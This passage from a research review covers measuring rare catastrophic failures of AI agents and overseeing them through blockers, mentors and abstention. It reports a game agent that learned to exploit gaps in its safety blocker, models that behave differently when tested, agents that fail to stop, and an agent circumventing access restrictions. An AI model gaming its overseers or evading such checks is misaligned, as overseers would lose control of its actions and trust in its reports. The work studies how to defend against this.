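In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to three orders of magnitude more requests than they had tested. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, including some with only 100 test requests, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

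They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers every request once. That chance can be high even if no single request is very likely to produce a bad output. With 1,000 test requests, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Forecasts of whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers were much more accurate, but they were based on multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to those may not reflect what it does when it acts freely.

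Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact text, but a model can express the same dangerous instruction in many ways, and the server agent could purge a file with several commands. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any reply that contained a key term. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, but the researchers had to generate at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests.

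### Failures that the estimate leaves out

All these estimates depend on a judge, which may be a person, a program or another model. When failures are very rare, false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. If one output in a million is a real failure and the judge also flags one harmless output in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. People can correct this by reading the flagged outputs. Failures that the judge misses are harder to find, because they aren't flagged and a proposal built around the judge's verdicts isn't designed to sample them more often. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that its judge cannot detect.

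Liu and colleagues tested what happens when evaluators broaden their definition of a failure after sampling. Two proposal-based methods had estimated the original rate to within 8%. Under the broader definition, the true rate was 29 in 100,000, but the samples from those two methods gave estimates of 11 and 12. The proposals had concentrated on the original kind of failure and produced too few of the new kind. Liu and colleagues' method gave estimates close to 29, because its samples still represented the model's full range of outputs. Evaluators can therefore rescore those samples with a better judge, but they first have to notice that the original judge was inadequate.

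A proposal can also miss a failure that the judge would recognize. Suppose, as before, that half of the server's sole copies are files that missed a backup and the other half have a "backup" that is only a link to the original. The company knows about the first kind, so it devotes 450 of 500 tests to files that missed a backup and draws the other 50 at random. It will usually get an estimate of around 0.00025, half the true risk. In about one evaluation in 80, a random test will destroy a linked file, which adds 0.02 to the estimate and makes it about 40 times too high. In the other 79, the standard error doesn't reflect the missing half of the risk.

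The 50 random tests are a common safeguard because they give every case some chance of being selected. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* uses a similar mixture to train robots. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones and using the ordinary estimate if the ordinary tests find several failures. This protects against missing common failures but not rare ones.

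Even a complete set of failures gives the wrong rate if the test inputs differ from those in real use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real ones come from the same source, but note that attackers may adapt to the model. The estimate can also be wrong if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently than it would in real use.

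If only the mix of cases changes, the company can update its estimate without new tests, provided the evaluator recorded the failure rate for each kind of file and not just the overall rate. The target policy destroys half of the sole copies it handles, so if the company moves to servers where one file in ten is a sole copy, the risk per decision rises from 0.0005 to 0.05.

### From a harmful output to a catastrophe

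A harmful reply rarely causes a catastrophe. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so a one-in-a-million behavior would occur 2,500 times daily. If each occurrence did irreparable damage, nobody could run such a service. Besides the rate of harmful outputs, the evaluator needs to know the chance that one leads to disaster, as with precursors in a nuclear plant.

Suppose the server agent writes a purge command for a sole copy once in 10,000 decisions, and the permission system blocks 99% of all purge commands. The risk is one in a million only if the system blocks these particular commands at the same rate as the rest. The agent may write them mainly when it is working from an administrator's account, which the permission system does not restrict, and the risk could then be close to one in 10,000. Sampling the agent's outputs more efficiently would improve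 only the estimate of how often it writes the commands. To find out how often they are blocked, the company has to run them on a copy of the servers that includes the real accounts and permissions.

Tests of single replies also miss harm that takes several steps, such as overwriting a file and then its backup. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations by simulating the user. The estimate would then also depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

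## Learning from an overseer who blocks or advises

An overseer can stop a company's agent from destroying a file during use, while tests can only measure how often it would. The overseer can either block the agent's worst actions or act as a mentor who shows it what to do when it asks. Either way, the agent can learn that an action is catastrophic without anyone carrying it out.

### Blocking catastrophes in video games

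Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested blocking on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). Nothing in these games is truly catastrophic, so they chose an outcome in each to treat as a catastrophe.

| Game | Outcome treated as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
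| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, which took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Because a missed catastrophe was much worse than a false alarm, they set the classifier to block any action that looked even slightly dangerous, as long as the agent could still learn the game.

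The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not learned from. It even stopped every attempt by an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, where points are easier to earn. An agent that profits from a catastrophe is in effect rewarded for finding the blocker's mistakes. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of dying to repeat the level, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. The classifier did not recognize this as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the classifier, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

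### Why penalties alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but had no blocker after the human left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never reached zero.

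To find out why, the researchers counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe while the blocker protected it.

| Attempts per 100 episodes | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses partly at random | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Agent always takes its most probable action | 7.9 | 0 |

The agent made most of these attempts because it kept learning. Like the agents that Lipton and colleagues studied, it gradually forgot the danger as it improved. The probability it assigned to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%. An agent trained with penalties alone has to cause another catastrophe to be reminded of the danger, whereas a blocked agent is reminded when it attempts one.

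Saunders and colleagues chose the three catastrophes because a person could prevent each one at the last moment without being skilled at the game. In Pong, for instance, the person could move the paddle up just before it reached the forbidden zone. Losing a point would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. On the server, an overseer can stop the agent just before it overwrites the only copy of some data. But if the agent turns off the nightly backups and a disk fails three weeks later, the overseer has no command to block just before the data is lost.

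### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a blocker as

time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophic attempt × catastrophic attempts needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. The time was short because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. Training a blocker takes longer when the agent is safer. An agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes would attempt one only about once in 100,000 decisions, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a more complex game, the estimate was at least a year.

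The server company would have the same problem. The target policy would destroy a file once in 2,000 decisions. If an administrator needs 30 seconds per decision to check for another copy, collecting 120 examples of destroyed files would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, compared with 25 years under the old policy.

Later work has reduced the amount of human oversight needed. Reddy and colleagues had their user judge invented sequences of behavior instead of waiting for the agent to attempt something dangerous. Developers can also give a language model a written rule, such as "never overwrite a file without a second copy", whereas the 2017 classifier had to learn the equivalent from images. In the theory of asking for help, developed mostly since 2017, the overseer doesn't have to watch while the agent is in familiar situations. None of this solves the problem seen in Road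 Runner, where the agent had a reason to find gaps in what the blocker had learned.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. In each situation, the agent either acts or asks, and if it asks, the mentor demonstrates an action. Let μₜ(x,y) be the payoff of action y in situation x at step t, which is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe. Let m(x) be the mentor's action. If the agent takes action yₜ in situation xₜ, its regret over T steps is

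regret = μ₁(x₁,m(x₁)) × … × μ_T(x_T,m(x_T)) − μ₁(x₁,y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T,y_T)

The first product is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in these situations, and the second is the agent's. If the mentor has a 99% chance and the agent 97%, the regret is 0.02. Plaut and colleagues require this total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as T grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero, since an agent that always asks would be safe but useless.

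The agent never observes the payoffs. It learns only from the mentor's demonstrations, so nobody has to tell it how dangerous an action is or why.

### Why asking is not enough in general

An agent that consults its mentor less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfect. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an example in which each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and the line is divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its ends. The safe action varies independently between sections, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

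Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent asks nothing in at least 90% of the sections, so it can only guess there and will be wrong on roughly 450,000 steps. If the risk in the middle of each section is 0.00005, a wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

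The proof uses more sections than questions, but fewer sections than steps. If there were as many sections as steps, the risk in each would be so small that even an agent that always guessed wrong would have a fair chance of survival.

### An algorithm that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

The proof assumes that the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if the rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many different patterns of actions the rules in a class can produce. The result for the VC dimension also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in any small region. For example, the class of rules of the form "archive any file with fewer than k copies" is simple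 in this sense.

For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a finite set of candidate rules that approximates the whole class, and give them equal weight.
2. In each situation, choose a candidate at random in proportion to its weight, and see which action it proposes.
3. On a small random fraction of steps, ask the mentor anyway, and reduce the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
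4. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If even that one is too different, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does, and record the case.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Step 3 limits the number of mistakes, and step 4 limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose one number describes each situation. If the deployment is a thousand times longer, the limit on the number of mistakes is about ten times higher, but the limit on the danger of each is a hundred times lower, so the bound on the total added risk falls by a factor of ten. These figures leave out factors that grow more slowly. The bound falls because the algorithm knows the length of the deployment beforehand and sets a stricter standard of similarity for a longer one.

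The drawback is that the agent asks many questions. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/42) over T steps, so halving the bound takes about four trillion times as many steps. A later result improves this to T^(−1/22), which still requires about four million times as many. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent that faces similar situations may need to ask far fewer questions. But an overseer who answers thousands of routine questions may stop reading them carefully, and the theory assumes that the mentor's answers never get worse.

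### Local generalization in place of positivity

The assumption behind step 4 is local generalization. It requires that for some number L, all situations x and x′, and every step t,

|μₜ(x,m(x)) − μₜ(x,m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The left side is the change in risk when the agent, in situation x, copies what the mentor did in x′ instead of doing what the mentor would do in x. If L is 0.01 and x and x′ are 0.1 apart, copying adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

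This replaces positivity. The agent gets the coverage it needs by asking the mentor rather than relying on the actions in an old log, and each answer also covers similar situations. It takes an unfamiliar action only after the mentor has demonstrated it. The outcome of the demonstration doesn't matter, because the mentor's choice is the evidence that the action is safe. For example, if the mentor never purges a file, the agent won't either, so it doesn't need to learn what purging does.

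Suppose the server agent describes each file by its number of copies. The mentor overwrites files that have two copies and archives files that have one. Overwriting has a risk of 0 for a file with two copies and 1 for a file with one. These files are a distance of 1 apart, so L must be at least 1. Once the agent's limit on distance is below 1, it will not extend the mentor's overwriting from files with two copies to files with one.

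If the description contains only a file's age and size, a sole copy can look identical to a file with three copies, and the agent will overwrite it without asking. Counting copies wouldn't solve this problem for the files whose "backup" is only a link to the original. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reply that the assumption requires only that some suitable description exists. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it must be able to measure how far apart situations are under it. They acknowledge that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

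Without an assumption like local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's rule is simple, because a single wrong action could be fatal no matter how closely the situation resembles an earlier one.

### Environments without a way back

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may get little work done. The 2025 paper therefore extends the theory to agents that must also earn rewards in environments where some actions are irreversible.

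The paper compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same place. An agent that falls into a trap therefore scores very badly, even though it could still count as asymptotically optimal.

The proof starts with a standard learner that gets feedback on every step, modifies it to get feedback only when it asks, and then adds the rule about unfamiliar situations so that it avoids catastrophe. The resulting algorithm also earns high rewards without further changes. If an algorithm guarantees that the expected sum of the risks it adds is at most R in every problem of this kind, then its total reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) × R below the mentor's, where each step can earn up to 1. With a million steps and an R of 0.001, the shortfall is at most about 1,000 out of a possible million.

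Plaut and colleagues do not think the algorithm is ready for practical use. It needs heavy computation and full information about the current situation, and the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps. They suggest starting the agent with existing data. For the server company, a log of an administrator's decisions could supply many of the answers in advance, even if it records no lost files.

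### Pessimism and delegation

Bayesian methods identify danger by comparing possible worlds instead of measuring similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a prior over a very large set of world-models. At each step, the agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 99%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models, much like the pessimistic learners that work from fixed logs. The probability that it asks the mentor depends on how much better the mentor might do, and it always asks if every option could earn zero reward.

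The safety proof uses the same idea as the two worlds in which purging is harmless or fatal. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that agrees with the true world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No record without the event can count against this model, because it has predicted everything as well as the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the model into account, so it avoids the event or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

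(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the prior probability of the fatal model divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this probability below 1% requires β to be 99.99999%.

The designers do not have to think of the catastrophe in advance, but a program must be able to determine from the agent's history and current action whether the event is occurring. Destroying the only copy of a file doesn't qualify if nothing the agent has seen shows that the file has no backup. The agent also treats harmless new actions as suspect. If nobody has ever made a backup before an overwrite, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will wait for the mentor to do it first. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking, but they give no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable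 except for very simple sets of models.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) makes stronger assumptions and gives a stronger guarantee. The agent delegates some decisions to an adviser and can eventually approach the best possible performance, not just the adviser's.

| Method | What the agent starts with | What the mentor must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A class of simple rules that includes the mentor's, and a measure of similarity | Safe, because the guarantee is relative to the mentor |
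| Cohen and Hutter | Priors that give some weight to the true world and the mentor's policy | Unlikely to cause the catastrophe |
| Kosoy | A finite list of possible worlds that includes the true one | Takes only safe actions, and sometimes the best one |

None of the three starting assumptions is easy to verify for a real server. A finite list of worlds is the least plausible, because whoever writes the list would have to include the danger. Cohen and Hutter's prior is broad enough to contain dangers nobody has imagined, but that breadth also makes it impossible to compute with. Similarity is the most practical, but the agent cannot tell if the similarity measure is wrong.

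### Mentors who do not know the danger

All of these guarantees depend on the mentor. Suppose an administrator overwrites half of all files but never overwrites a file that the backup list shows has no backup. The administrator doesn't know that one file in 2,000 has only a link as its backup. Over 10,000 decisions, the administrator has a 92% chance of destroying at least one file. An agent that imitates the administrator perfectly has the same chance, even though its regret is zero. Plaut and colleagues respond that if no mentor is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should use an AI system for that task.

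Mentors have one advantage over blockers, because a mentor only has to behave safely, while a blocker has to understand the agent's plan to stop it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize a complicated and disastrous plan that they would never come up with themselves. The advantage disappears when the dangerous action is part of the mentor's ordinary work, as overwriting linked files is for the administrator.

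The problem is harder when a catastrophe is already on its way, because doing nothing is also dangerous. One version of delegative learning allows for an adviser who cannot prevent the catastrophe alone. In a worked example, the adviser would almost certainly fail to find the long sequence of actions that removes the danger, but an agent that learns from the adviser succeeds with probability close to 1. The adviser must still have some chance of taking the right next step, and must act sensibly once the danger has passed.

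### Abstaining without a mentor

When no mentor is available, the agent can sometimes do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let an agent choose in each situation between abstaining, which always earns 0, and following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

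Caution is provably necessary when extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, because an agent that always acts on the first step can then have an infinite expected loss. But caution provably can't guarantee good performance when every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent can't safely find out whether acting would be beneficial.

Their algorithm never acts outside a trusted region around the most familiar situation. It divides this region into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until the results show that doing so is harmful. Its average loss per step, compared with always making the better choice, approaches zero.

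The agent still learns from its own mistakes, and the trusted region only keeps them from being too large. This suits problems where the agent can learn from small losses how to avoid large ones. In the server log a file is either intact or gone, so the agent would have to destroy a file before it learned anything useful. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough deployment can make up for any loss. Abstaining must also be safe, which it isn't for a car in moving traffic or a server whose disk is about to fill up.

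### Agents that do not stop

In the theory, a fixed rule makes the agent ask or abstain, but a language-model agent usually has to decide for itself whether to do so. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether telling agents that they may quit makes them safer. They gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks, and instructions that left out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

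| Instructions | Average change in safety (scale of 0 to 3) | Average change in helpfulness (scale of 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit if it cannot rule out harm or needs more information | +0.40 | −0.03 |

An agent given only the option to quit could notice two addresses and still send the money to the first. The stronger instruction worked much better on some models than on others. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly.

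The small drop in helpfulness probably understates how much helpfulness would fall in ordinary work. The researchers used tasks in which stopping was often the right response, and most of the models had helpfulness scores of around 1 or lower before the change, so their scores had little room to fall. An agent that quits before doing anything risky also gets the highest safety score automatically. A language model both simulated the tools and assigned the scores.

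A fairer test includes both tasks that the agent should complete and tasks that it should refuse. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should act, but abstained in only 59.1% of the cases where they should abstain. Even on tasks that a model could otherwise solve, the median agent failed to stop in 41% of the versions where it should have. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for abstaining. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

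An agent that fails to stop 40% of the time can't be left to decide when to ask. The server company could instead have the permission system hold every overwrite of a file that has no confirmed second copy and send it to an administrator. The agent might then look for a way around the hold, as the Road Runner agent did with its blocker and Claude did with access restrictions in the incidents Anthropic reported.
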